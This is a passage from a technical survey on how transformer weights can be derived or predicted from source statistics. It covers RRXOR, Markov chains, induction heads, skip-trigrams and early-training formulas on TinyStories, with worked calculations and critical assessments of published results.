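On RRXOR, any two tokens are statistically independent, whatever the distance between them. Dependence appears only in groups of three. Three successive tokens contain an even number of 1s with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for coin flips, and a correctly aligned triple always does. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* warns that someone who measured only pairwise information might mistake the process for structureless white noise. *Fraudulent White Noise* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2019) shows that a process can have structure that is undetectable in the statistics of pairs, triples and all larger groups up to a chosen size.

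Choosing the contributions of all tokens jointly, rather than separately, can improve slightly on the constrained update for Mess3, but not for RRXOR. RRXOR's tokens are pairwise independent, so both methods give the same contributions. The constrained update is therefore already the best additive estimate of the hidden state, and it still predicts no better than chance.

Piotrowski and colleagues limit their claims to Mess3, which gives every token sequence a nonzero probability. In RRXOR, only 436 of the 1,024 possible ten-token sequences can occur. The shorthand formula in their main text fails here because D0 never emits a 1, so normalising its row would mean dividing zero by zero. They expected slight modifications, based on the more general formula in their appendix, to cover such sources. The general formula, which is the one used above, does give a definite answer for RRXOR, but that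 answer does not help predict the next token.

The derivation fails even without forbidden sequences. If the source gave the wrong XOR 10% of the time, every sequence would be possible, and the corrections would still cancel exactly.

### What one layer could still do

None of this shows that a single-layer transformer cannot learn RRXOR. The derivation assumes that attention adds up changes in belief, but attention could instead carry the tokens themselves and leave the MLP to combine them. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the current position and the one before, and its OV vectors have length 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. Doubling the output gives $u$, the number of 1s among the last two tokens. Two hidden units of an MLP are then enough to compute their XOR:

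$$\mathrm{XOR}=\max(0,u)-2\max(0,u-1).$$

This lets the network assign probability 2/3 to the token that would complete a triple. Its loss falls from 1 bit to 0.918 bits, about a quarter of the possible reduction. The earlier token now strongly affects the prediction, although its OV vector doesn't represent any change in belief.

The rest of the saving depends on the alignment, which the network has to infer from older triples. A sum whose weights fall by more than half at each step would give every context its own value, so one head could in principle pass all the information to the MLP. The MLP would then have to compute a very jagged function, because changing one old token can rule out an alignment and reverse the prediction. It would take an experiment to find out whether gradient descent could find such a function with a few hundred hidden units.

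Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore does not require the linear map that the derivation assumes.

### Beliefs spread across layers

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on RRXOR and looked for the 36 beliefs with the same kind of regression that had recovered the Mess3 fractal. They did not find the beliefs in any single layer, including the last, but the regression recovered them well when they concatenated the residual streams of all the layers.

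They also used the recovered points to test whether the network keeps more than its next-token predictions, which they could not show with Mess3. Distances between the points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

Their explanation for the last layer is that different beliefs can share the same next-token probabilities. On RRXOR, the 36 beliefs lead to only 11 different predictions, and ten of the beliefs give each token a probability of 1/2. Predictions at later positions depend on the distinctions between these beliefs, but the last layer feeds only the unembedding, so it can discard those distinctions.

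This explains the last layer better than the earlier ones. Later positions can still use a middle layer's output, and the argument doesn't explain why the full set of beliefs is missing there too. Perhaps different components write different parts of the belief in overlapping directions. A regression on the joined streams can subtract one layer's stream from the next to recover what each component added, which a regression on a single stream cannot do.

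The joined regression can also fit more by chance, because its four streams of 64 numbers give it 256 inputs, while RRXOR allows only 1,046 different contexts of one to ten tokens. Chance alone could explain about a quarter of the variance, so it is unlikely to account for the whole result, but checking the fit on held-out contexts would matter more here than on Mess3.

The layers behaved differently in other experiments. In *Beliefs in feedback*, whose sources include Mess3, decoding errors were lower in later layers. Balcells and colleagues found that in large language models, beliefs become decodable in the early to middle layers and remain so. RRXOR may therefore be unusual, and the obvious possible reason is that many of its beliefs lead to the same prediction.

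### The hackathon follow-up

Apart Research and two partner organisations ran the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a research hackathon, from 25 to 27 July 2025. One team applied the constrained update to RRXOR at the suggestion of Paul Riechers, who had helped develop the update. The team got the same zero for earlier tokens, then examined a trained network to see what its attention did instead.

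The network had four layers with four heads each and no layer normalisation. In most heads in the last layer, attention appeared to decay roughly exponentially with distance between tokens. On Mess3 this pattern had appeared in the first layer. The team could not identify what in RRXOR would set the rate of decay, which may also have differed between heads. The OV vectors clustered loosely by token but were far from parallel.

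The team reports that the network reached 89% of optimal, meaning that the lowest possible loss was 89% of the loss it achieved. But a network that ignores its input also scores well on that ratio. With a context of ten tokens, like that of Shai and colleagues, the lowest possible loss averages 0.834 bits. Guessing 1/2 every time would then score 83%, and a score of 89% would mean that the network had achieved only 38% of the possible reduction in loss from that baseline. For very long contexts, the same score would mean about 75% of the possible reduction. In either case, the network still had much of the structure to learn, so its attention patterns might change with more training.

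The two resemblances to Mess3 are weak evidence. Each token's embedding stays in the residual stream unless something removes it, so we should expect some clustering by token even in the last layer. The transition matrix cannot produce a gradual decay, because all its eigenvalues have size 0 or 1. The decay could arise because recent tokens often determine the alignment and make older ones redundant, or it could be a by-product of short training.

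The team did most of the work in two and a half days and calls its evidence preliminary. It later corrected small errors in the theory and in the analysis of the OV vectors, and changed its main conclusion to say that the constrained update seemingly fails on RRXOR. The later analysis used the same trained network, so nobody has yet shown that the patterns recur in a second one. The cancellation does not depend on any of this, because it follows from the source alone.

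### What a repaired derivation would need

A derivation that works on RRXOR has to include corrections for combinations of tokens. The simplest correction depends on the last two tokens. If they differ, it raises the probability of D1 by 1/6 and lowers that of D0 by 1/6, and if they agree, it does the reverse. Adding this correction to the constrained belief after 0, 1 gives the exact belief. But D0 and D1 both lead to S, so this correction also vanishes after one step.

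The evidence that lasts comes from groups of three successive tokens. An even number of 1s in a group raises the probability that it is an aligned triple from 1/3 to 1/2, and an odd number lowers it to zero. This correction belongs to the complex eigenvalues of magnitude 1, so it moves around the cycle with the source and never shrinks.

That suggests a design with two layers. At each position, the first attention layer would gather the last three tokens, and its MLP would compute whether they contain an even number of 1s. In the second layer, three heads would each collect these results from every third position, one head for each alignment. Each head could give even groups a small positive score and odd groups a large negative one, so that a single odd group outweighs all the even ones. Since a head averages the scores, the last MLP would also have to account for the number of positions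 before turning them into a prediction.

The derivation would also have to drop the assumption that one linear map recovers the whole belief from the stream after the first attention layer. It would have to describe separately what each layer holds: neighbouring tokens, then their parity, then the alignment. In this design, the second layer's attention would depend on the distance modulo three and would not fade smoothly. One could check a fully trained network for that pattern directly, though training might find a different solution.

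## Applying the method to Markov chains with visible states

In a first-order Markov chain with visible states, each token is the state of the source, so the last token determines the probabilities of the next one and earlier tokens add no information. This makes the ideal weights easy to write down, so researchers can focus on whether training reaches them.

### Ideal weights for a two-state chain

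The simplest such source has two tokens. After a 0 it switches to 1 with probability $p$, and after a 1 it switches to 0 with probability $q$. Its transition matrix is

$$T=\begin{bmatrix}1-p&p\\q&1-q\end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and $1-p-q$. In the long run, 1s make up a share $\pi_1=p/(p+q)$ of the tokens and 0s make up the rest, $\pi_0$. The constrained belief update would do badly here, as it did for Mess3 at $\alpha=1$, because it keeps adding corrections for old tokens.

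With two tokens, the network only has to get the log-odds of a 1 right, which is the difference between the two logits. Let $x$ be the current token, $\vec e$ the difference between the embeddings of 1 and 0, $\vec a$ the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix, and $b$ a constant. If attention and the MLP add nothing to the stream, the log-odds are $(\vec a\cdot\vec e)\,x+b$. The prediction is exact when

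$$b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \vec a\cdot\vec e=\ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

For $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, these are −1.39 and 2.23. The log-odds of a 1 are then −1.39 after a 0 and 0.85 after a 1, which correspond to the correct probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7.

A head whose OV vectors are zero adds nothing, no matter where it attends. The theory therefore does not constrain the attention pattern on this source, whereas on Mess3 the pattern was its most testable prediction.

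Many language models save parameters by using the same vectors for the embedding and the unembedding (weight tying). Then $\vec a=\vec e$, so $\vec a\cdot\vec e$ is a squared length and cannot be negative. Since $(1-p)(1-q)-pq=1-p-q$, the required logarithm has the same sign as the second eigenvalue, $1-p-q$, and both are negative exactly when $p+q$ exceeds 1. Such a chain tends to alternate, so tied embeddings cannot fit it on their own because they can only favour repetition.

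*Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi et al., 2024) solves this problem by using the MLP to reverse the sign. The construction works even when the stream is a single number and the MLP has a single hidden unit. For $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, the hidden unit multiplies the stream by 2.18, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by −2.18.

| Quantity | After a 0 | After a 1 |
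|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output of the MLP | 0 | −2.39 |
| Stream after the MLP | −0.5 | −1.89 |
| Log-odds of a 1, with $b=0.5$ | 0 | −1.39 |
| Probability of a 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With three or more states, weight tying imposes a further restriction. If attention and the MLP contribute nothing, the inner product that raises the logit of token $j$ after token $i$ raises the logit of $i$ after $j by the same amount. Such a network can represent only chains whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards. A chain that mostly cycles from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0 would need the MLP or separate output weights.

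### Which weights training finds

Makkuva and colleagues trained a single-layer network with tied weights on sequences of 1,024 tokens, with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$. The network had a stream of four numbers, 16 hidden units in the MLP and no layer normalisation. Its loss reached the theoretical minimum. The head's output was about 1% as long as the stream it was added to, and the place vectors were nearly the same at every position. Both results fit a source in which the next token depends on the current token but not on earlier tokens or position.

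They then put the average weights from five runs into a formula for the whole network, which gave the probability of a 1 as 0.199 after a 0 and 0.694 after a 1. In this formula, the embeddings alone would separate the log-odds of a 1 in the two cases by 0.52, and the MLP adds the other 1.69. Their written solution for this chain has the MLP switched off, so training found a different solution with almost the same predictions.

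Optimal prediction is not enough to derive all the weights, because only training determines how the network divides the log-odds between the direct path and the MLP.

### A minimum that ignores the input

Training can also fail to reach the optimum. Makkuva and colleagues prove that the loss of a network with tied weights has a bad local minimum whenever $p+q>1$, which is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though better weights exist. The theorem applies to a single layer with one head and no layer normalisation, a chain that has already reached its long-run distribution, and the loss averaged over all sequences.

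At this minimum, $\vec e$ is zero, attention and the MLP add nothing, and $b=\ln(p/q)$. The network predicts a 1 with probability $\pi_1$ after every context. Its excess loss equals the mutual information between neighbouring tokens, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. At $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, $\pi_1$ is 0.385, while the correct probabilities are 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. The network's loss is 0.961 bits per token, compared with the optimal 0.893.

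A short calculation shows why it is stuck. Suppose $\vec e$ grows slightly from zero. The log-odds after a 1 then rise by $\lVert\vec e\rVert^2$, and with the best choice of $b$ the loss changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx\pi_0\pi_1\,(p+q-1)\,\lVert\vec e\rVert^2$$

nats. When $p+q>1$ this is positive in every direction, because any small embedding makes the network expect repetition from a source that tends to alternate. The MLP could reverse the sign, but near this point its effect on the output is much smaller, since it has to pass through extra weights that are themselves close to zero.

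If the weights are not tied, $\vec a$ can point against $\vec e$ from the start, and the local minimum becomes a saddle point, from which some direction lowers the loss. The theorem for untied weights establishes only that this direction exists. In the experiments, untied networks reached the optimum at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, while tied ones often ended up at the constant prediction. In tied networks with two or more layers, the loss first levelled off at that of the constant prediction, then fell to the optimum. Makkuva and colleagues have no proof for deeper networks.

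A negative eigenvalue also caused a problem on Mess3, where it made a second head necessary because attention weights are positive. Attention plays no part in the problem here, and untying the weights removes it even with a single idle head. The fact that both eigenvalues are negative is therefore no evidence of a shared cause.

### How the starting point decides the outcome

A follow-up by Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, asks when training ends at which minimum. They noticed that the trained weight matrices were nearly of rank one, meaning that each carried information along a single direction, and that networks started in this form stayed in it. This let them replace the tied network with two numbers, $e$ for the size of the embedding and $w$ for the strength of the MLP. With attention switched off and $b$ always at its best value, the prediction is exact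 when

$$e^2\,(1+2w|w|)=\ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

The bracket is the combined effect of the direct path and the MLP. It is negative only if $w$ is below $-1/\sqrt2$ (about −0.71). An alternating chain therefore needs $w$ below this threshold, but standard training starts with both $e$ and $w$ near zero, where the bracket is about 1. From there, shrinking $e$ lowers the loss fastest. Once $e$ reaches zero, $w$ has no effect on the output, so it stops changing too.

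Makkuva and colleagues make this exact for gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Along any path that does not start at $w=0$, the quantity

$$e^2-w^2-\mathrm{sign}(w)\ln|w|$$

stays constant, so the starting point determines the curve that training follows. From $w=-0.02$, a typical size for a standard random start, the flow reaches the optimum of an alternating chain only if $e$ is larger than about 1.75 in magnitude. From a positive $w$ it never does. If $p+q<1$, on the other hand, a small random start almost always leads to the optimum.

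These repetitive chains also have bad minima, at $e=0$ and $w$ below −0.71, where the MLP reverses a signal that already had the right sign. Training from small random initial weights does not lead to them. The first paper's condition on $p+q$ is therefore mainly about where training ends up, and less about which chains have bad minima.

In the two-number model, one region of starting points leads to the optimum for both kinds of chain. Makkuva and colleagues tested this region on the full single-layer network at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$. Training reached the optimum when every embedding entry started at 0.5 and the MLP weights started at constant values of 1 and −1, but a standard start with a spread of 0.02 led to the constant prediction. The two-number model was therefore useful for choosing the starting weights of a much larger network. When they added a third number for attention, without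 the softmax, they could still prove that training converges to a critical point, but they could not prove which starting points lead to the optimum.

### A chain that depends on the token before last

The model needs attention when the next token depends on the token before the current one. Makkuva and colleagues built such a source by interleaving two independent chains with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, so the current token doesn't help predict the next one. With ideal weights, one head attends to the previous position and copies its token, and the output weights convert that token into log-odds.

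With attention over the full context, training did not find this solution. The networks predicted the long-run frequencies even though $p+q<1$, with tied or untied weights and at every depth tested. When attention was restricted to a window of recent tokens, a single layer learned the correct probabilities with windows of up to about 50 tokens but still predicted the long-run frequencies with a window of 100. The largest window that worked was smaller in deeper networks.

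A plausible reason is that an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly. In a window of 100 tokens, the useful token then makes up only about 1% of the head's output, so its training signal is weak. If this is right, the Mess3 experiments avoided the problem because their contexts were only ten tokens long, and the fact that the derivation succeeded there does not guarantee that training would find the same weights in a long context.

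### Learning in stages

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, follow the attention weights themselves through training. Their source repeats its current token with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a new one according to fixed frequencies $\pi$:

$$T=\lambda I+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf 1\pi,\qquad 0<\lambda<1 .$$

All eigenvalues other than 1 equal $\lambda$. The hidden states in the running Mess3 example follow a chain of the same form, with $\lambda=0.55$ and equal frequencies. Here, the states are visible and one token is much more common than the others. A two-state chain also has this form, with $\lambda=1-p-q$, so the theory covers repetitive chains but not alternating ones.

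Their network has no MLP, no place vectors and no residual connection around the attention layer. The current token can affect the prediction only through attention, so the idle head of the earlier solution is no longer an option. The head has to learn to attend to copies of the current token. Chen and colleagues start from very small weights and divide training into four stages:

1. The embeddings and output weights line up along a single direction set by the token frequencies. Attention hardly changes, because its gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero.
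2. The network predicts the long-run frequencies whatever the context. In this model that point is a saddle, and the way out is through attention, which grows exponentially and concentrates on the most common token. This is the focus.
3. The growing attention pushes the embedding of the common token and those of the rarer tokens apart. The rarer tokens then attend less to the common one, which is the dilution.
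4. The network now distinguishes the common token from the rest but treats the rest alike. If they all had exactly the same frequency, the forces on the weights would cancel. A small difference in frequency breaks the tie and opens a new direction for the embeddings, and the cycle starts again with the next most common token.

Chen and colleagues observed these stages on chains with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. Every other token's attention to the most common token rose between steps 350 and 550 and then fell again. The most common token's attention to itself did not follow this pattern. The same small network showed similar rises and falls on two collections of English text.

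The mathematics describes training near one critical point at a time. The movement of the weights from one such point to the next has been observed but not proved, and the calculation for the last stage uses only three tokens. The account also depends on the network having no residual connection. In the networks of Makkuva and colleagues, a residual connection carried the current token directly to the output and attention remained negligible throughout, so we should not expect focus and dilution in every single-layer transformer trained on Markov data.

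### Estimating the chain from the context

All these networks can store the transition probabilities in their weights, because the source never changes. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) instead draw a new transition matrix for every sequence. The network therefore has to estimate the matrix from the earlier tokens in the sequence, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

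The best estimate depends on counts of neighbouring pairs. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times that token $j$ has followed token $i$ so far, $N_i$ the number of times that any token has followed $i$, and $k$ the number of states. If all rows of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the estimated probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

Suppose the context is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The current token is a 0, and the three earlier 0s were followed by 1, 0 and 1. The estimated probability that the next token is a 1 is therefore $3/5$. This estimate ignores the small amount of evidence in the first token of the sequence. A network that only counted single tokens would predict a probability of $1/2$, because the context contains four of each.

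A single attention layer can count how often each token occurs by attending evenly to every position. It cannot directly pick out the tokens that followed a 0, because each position's key and OV vector depend only on the token there and its position. As with RRXOR, an MLP could in principle recover those tokens from the head's output, but the function it would need becomes impractical as the context grows.

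### The best single linear layer

One layer has a better chance when the data is presented differently. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the network many short chains from the same source and train it to predict the last state of one more. Each column of the input holds a whole chain, so neighbouring states are already side by side before the attention layer. That layer has no softmax, and the training loss is squared error.

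For chains of two states, each with the values 0 or 1, they derive the best possible weights exactly. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the first and second state of example $i$, and bars denote averages over the examples, the layer can only produce predictions of the form

$$\hat y=x\,\big(c_1\,\overline{x}+c_2\,\overline{xy}+c_3\,\overline{y}\big),$$

where $x$ is the first state of the chain to be completed. Suppose there are ten examples, half of all chains start with a 1 on average, and every transition probability is equally likely. The formula of Ding and colleagues then gives coefficients of about 0.07, 0.91 and 0.42.

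Even this best layer is a poor estimator. When $x=0$, its prediction is always zero, whatever the examples are. When $x=1$, its prediction depends on chains that start with a 0, which carry no information about transitions from 1. For example, if five of the ten examples start with a 1 and four of those five stay at 1, the exact estimate is $5/7$, or 0.71. The layer predicts 0.61 if one of the other five chains moves from 0 to 1, and 0.78 if all five do. The layer is linear in the averages, so it cannot divide the number of 1-to-1 transitions by the number of chains that start with a 1. As the number of examples grows, $c_2$ approaches 2 and the other coefficients approach zero. The prediction for $x=1$ then becomes correct, because the fraction of chains that start with a 1 approaches its known average of one half, and dividing by one half is the same as multiplying by 2.

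For longer chains, Ding and colleagues treat each combination of weights that appears in the output as a separate free number. The optimization problem then has a single solution, which ordinary matrix algebra can find. Recovering the weights from this solution is harder. Chains of six states have 105 such numbers but only 36 weights, and often no weights fit. Ding and colleagues prove that finding weights that do fit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the chains get longer.

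The result concerns this conversion and does not show how hard the layer is to train, since gradient descent adjusts the real weights and never has to solve the conversion problem. In outline, the proof encodes a known hard problem by choosing constants to suit it. A given chain length and set of probabilities fix those constants, so the cases arising from real Markov data may not be among the hard ones. Still, the approach of Piotrowski and colleagues may be harder to apply in general than on Mess3, where solving for the weights took a few lines of algebra.

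Ding and colleagues report that accuracy on three-state chains rose from 0.55 with one linear layer to 0.98 with three. But if the transition probabilities were uniformly random, as in the theory, even someone who knew them would guess the next state correctly less than 70% of the time. The experiment must have used more predictable chains or a different measure of accuracy, so its results are only weak evidence that depth helps.

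### What a second layer adds

Edelman and colleagues give a two-layer construction, without MLPs, that counts pairs of adjacent tokens in an ordinary sequence. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that token into unused coordinates of the residual stream, so it holds both its own token and the previous one. In the second layer, the query contains the current token and the keys contain the copied tokens, so the current position attends only to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

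In the context 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the last position gives a weight of 1/3 each to positions 3, 5 and 6, which hold 1, 0 and 1. Adding up the weights on each token gives a 1 a share of 2/3. The softmax does the division that the linear layer could not, because it spreads a total weight of one over however many matches there are. (Position 1 has no predecessor and can attend only to itself, so it would add a false pair if the current token were a 1.)

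The construction outputs the raw share of 2/3, without the correction for small counts that would lower it to 3/5. A network trained to predict next tokens also needs log-probabilities before its final softmax, and applying the softmax directly to shares of 1/3 and 2/3 gives 0.42 and 0.58. Larger output weights would reduce this error, and an MLP could remove it. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks that came close to the best possible predictions. As in the construction, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

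Training reached this solution in three steps. The networks first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and finally switched rapidly to pair counts. Edelman and colleagues attribute the sudden switch to the dependence between the layers, since the first layer gets a useful training signal only to the extent that the second is already close to its correct weights. The single-token solution seems to delay learning. When the researchers changed the training chains so that single-token frequencies didn't help prediction, the networks learned pair counts sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

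## Deriving weights for natural text

Every derivation so far started from known probabilities, or from a known way of drawing them. Nobody has such probabilities for natural text, and counts from a corpus can replace them only when the context is very short. A large corpus contains the common pairs of tokens often enough to estimate their frequencies, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ contexts of ten tokens. Most ten-token contexts in the corpus occur only once, and one continuation is too little data to estimate the probabilities of the next token.

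A network with no attention and no MLP predicts from the current token alone, so its best prediction is the frequency with which each token follows that one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices should then approximate the logarithms of these bigram probabilities (a bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens). The match cannot be exact, because the rank of the product is at most the width of the residual stream, which is far smaller than the vocabulary.

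Researchers have gone beyond pairs by reading larger tables out of trained weights and by calculating how the first steps of training change the weights.

### Reading tables out of a trained model

A one-layer model without an MLP is simple enough to multiply out. Let $t_s$ be a column vector with a 1 in the row of the token at position $s$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $W_E$ and $W_U$ be the embedding and unembedding matrices. Leaving out position vectors and layer normalisation, the logits at position $d$ are

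$$W_UW_E\,t_d+\sum_h\sum_{s\le d}A^{h}_{d,s}\;W_UW^h_OW^h_VW_E\,t_s .$$

The first term is the direct path, which carries the current token to the output and can only act as a table of token pairs. In a model with attention, it tends to hold the pairs that more general patterns do not cover. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Each head adds a path that connects a source token, the current token and the next token. The table $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$ gives the attention score between a current token and a source token, and $W_UW_OW_VW_E$ gives the effect of a source token on each possible next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, in which a source token, possibly far back, combines with the current token to change the probability of the next one. For example, the tokeniser may treat " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph"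 without the space into "R" and "alph". If " Ralph" appeared earlier and the current token is "R", a head can attend to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

Most heads did some kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of each head's table of effects, because a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model were copying significantly. They consider this strong evidence but not proof, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits.

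The separation of the two tables forces certain errors. Suppose a head should raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Let the weight on "keep" be 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.25 when it is "at", and let "keep" add 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" at full attention. The head then makes these additions:

| Source and current token | Added to the logit of "mind" | Added to the logit of "bay" |
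|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2 | 2 |
| keep … at | 1 | 1 |

The head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Changing the numbers does not help, because the two rows are always proportional. A second head would solve the problem, because one head could link "in" to "mind" and the other could link "at" to "bay". The direct path could also offset most of the error by lowering "bay" after every "in", which does little harm to other predictions because "in bay" is rare anyway. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their trained models but did not measure how much the errors add to the loss.

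The size of an effect also depends on the rest of the context, so it cannot be read from the two tables alone. Suppose that when the current token is "in", the exponentiated score is 9 for "keep" and 1 for every other token. In a context of ten tokens, "keep" receives half the attention and adds 2 to the logit of "mind". In a context of 100 tokens, it receives 9/108 of the attention and adds only 0.33. If one of the other tokens in the short context had an exponentiated score of 81, the effect would shrink about as much. Within a head, more attention to one token means less for the others, so the effects of skip-trigrams do not simply add up.

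This method shows what the weights of a trained network do, but it doesn't predict their values. A network that split the patterns differently between its heads could make the same predictions, so an entry near zero in one head may only mean that another head already accounts for that pattern.

### What the first steps of training write into the weights

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) predict weights from statistics of the training text. They calculate where gradient descent takes weights that start at or extremely close to zero, rather than which weights would be best.

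The network has single-head attention layers and no MLP or layer normalisation. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, so the residual stream is as wide as the vocabulary and there is no embedding matrix to learn. An output matrix $U$ maps the residual stream directly to logits, combining the roles of the embedding and unembedding. Each layer has a matrix $S$ of scores between tokens, one learned score for each distance between positions, and a value matrix $V$ that combines $W_V$ and $W_O$. Every training step uses the whole corpus and the same learning rate $\eta$.

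With all weights at zero, the network gives each of the $|\mathcal V|$ tokens the same probability. The first step changes only $U$, because the gradients of the other weights contain a factor of $U$, which is still zero. It moves $U$ in the direction of the matrix

$$B_{ij}=P(i)\left[P(j\mid i)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\right],$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $P(j\mid i)$ is the probability that $j$ comes next.

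The second step also changes $V$. Attention is still even, so each position averages over everything up to and including itself. The relevant statistic measures how much of the text before a token $k$ consists of a token $a$:

$$\Phi_{ka}=\frac1L\sum_{d=1}^{L}\frac1d\sum_{s=1}^{d}P(z_{d+1}=k,\;z_s=a)-\mu_a .$$

Here $L$ is the length of the training sequences and $\mu_a$ makes each column sum to zero. The attention scores start to change at the third step, once both $U$ and $V$ are non-zero.

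Write $\tau$ for the number of steps times the learning rate. After more than a few steps, the leading terms are approximately

$$U\approx\tau B,\qquad V\approx\frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\Phi^\top B^\top,\qquad S\approx\frac{\tau^4}{8}\,R .$$

The powers of $\tau$ follow from the order in which the weights start to move. $U$ grows linearly in $\tau$. The gradient of $V$ is proportional to $U$, so $V$ grows as $\tau^2/2$. The gradient of $S$ is proportional to the product of $U$ and $V$, which is $\tau^3/2$, so $S$ grows as $\tau^4/8$.

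The value matrix affects the logits through its product with the output table, which is proportional to $\Phi^\top B^\top B$. The matrix $B^\top B$ compares tokens by what comes directly before them, so it links words that can replace one another. In *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, it links "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared". The matrix $\Phi$ links "fish" with "pond" and "lake". An earlier "pond" therefore raises the logits of words that tend to come later in the same story, such as "fish", and of words that could replace them.

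The matrix $R$ describes which sources would have been useful. At each position, the gradient raises a source's score if more attention to it would have raised the logit of the actual next token, relative to the average over all available sources. $R$ averages this advantage for each pair of current token and source token. The scores for distance come from the same calculation, averaged for each distance instead.

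These weights differ from those needed for optimal prediction, even for simple pairs. Suppose the vocabulary has 3,000 words. "Red" makes up 0.1% of the text and "ball" follows it 20% of the time, while "the" makes up 5% and "park" follows it 2% of the time.

| Pair | Entry in $B$ | Logarithm of the probability relative to a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| red, ball | 0.00020 | 6.4 |
| the, park | 0.00098 | 4.1 |

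Early training gives the second pair about five times as much weight as the first because "the" is so common, but an optimal table of pairs would give the first pair more weight. The formula for $U$ must therefore fail at some point between the early weights and the optimal ones.

### How long the formulas hold

For one layer and a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens, Im and colleagues prove limits on the error of each formula as long as

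$$\tau\le\frac{3}{8L^{3/8}} .$$

With sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the result covers ten training steps. A similar theorem holds for models with several layers, where every layer starts out with the same leading terms. With three layers and the same settings, it covers five steps.

The theorem's error bound is also loose for attention. It allows an error of up to $6\tau^5L$ in $S$, while the predicted term is $\tau^4R/8$. At $L=200$, the allowed error exceeds the prediction unless $\tau$ is below about a ten-thousandth of the size of $R$. The support for the attention formula therefore comes mainly from experiments.

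The theorem for random starting weights requires them to be almost exactly zero. At these settings and a vocabulary of 3,000, their standard deviation must be at most about $2\times10^{-13}$. A common choice in practice is 0.02, about a hundred billion times larger.

The weights also depend on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is why $B$ contains the frequency of the current token. Adam, which is used to train most language models, uses only the sign of the gradient in its first step and moves every weight by nearly the same amount, so a rare pair gains as much weight as a common one. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) describes related work by Kunstner and Bach on a linear model of token pairs, in which replacing gradient descent with a version that uses only the gradient's signs changes how learning depends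 on vocabulary size.

### Tests on trained models

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their network on 65,536 *TinyStories* sequences with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted weights, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest similarities over 100 passes through the data were 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output table. Results were similar over ten passes with a tokeniser that used 10,000 word pieces.

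The batches contained 2,048 sequences, so 100 passes are 3,200 steps, far more than the five that the theorem covers. But the network had still learned very little by then. $\tau$ had reached 16, so for a token that makes up 5% of the text and is followed by a particular token 30% of the time, the formula gives an output weight of only 0.24, which multiplies the odds of that successor by 1.27.

A run with a learning rate of 0.05 went ten times further. All the similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, while the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35 nats. The theorem does not cover even the first step at this rate, so the formulas remain informative much longer than the proof guarantees. The network still predicted poorly at the end, with the same loss as choosing among about 210 equally likely words.

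Common words dominate these scores. Each row of $B$ is proportional to the frequency of its token, and cosine similarity depends on products of entries, so a word that makes up 0.01% of the text counts only 1/250,000 as much as an equally predictive word that makes up 5%. A similarity of 0.9985 is therefore possible even with large errors for rarer words such as "pond". The lists of associated words that Im and colleagues print don't show whether the learned weights are accurate for these words, because the lists come from the corpus statistics rather than the weights.

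They also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time, in the network trained at the higher rate:

| Matrix changed | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Attention scores, first, second or third layer | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value matrix, first, second or third layer | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output table | 8.287 |

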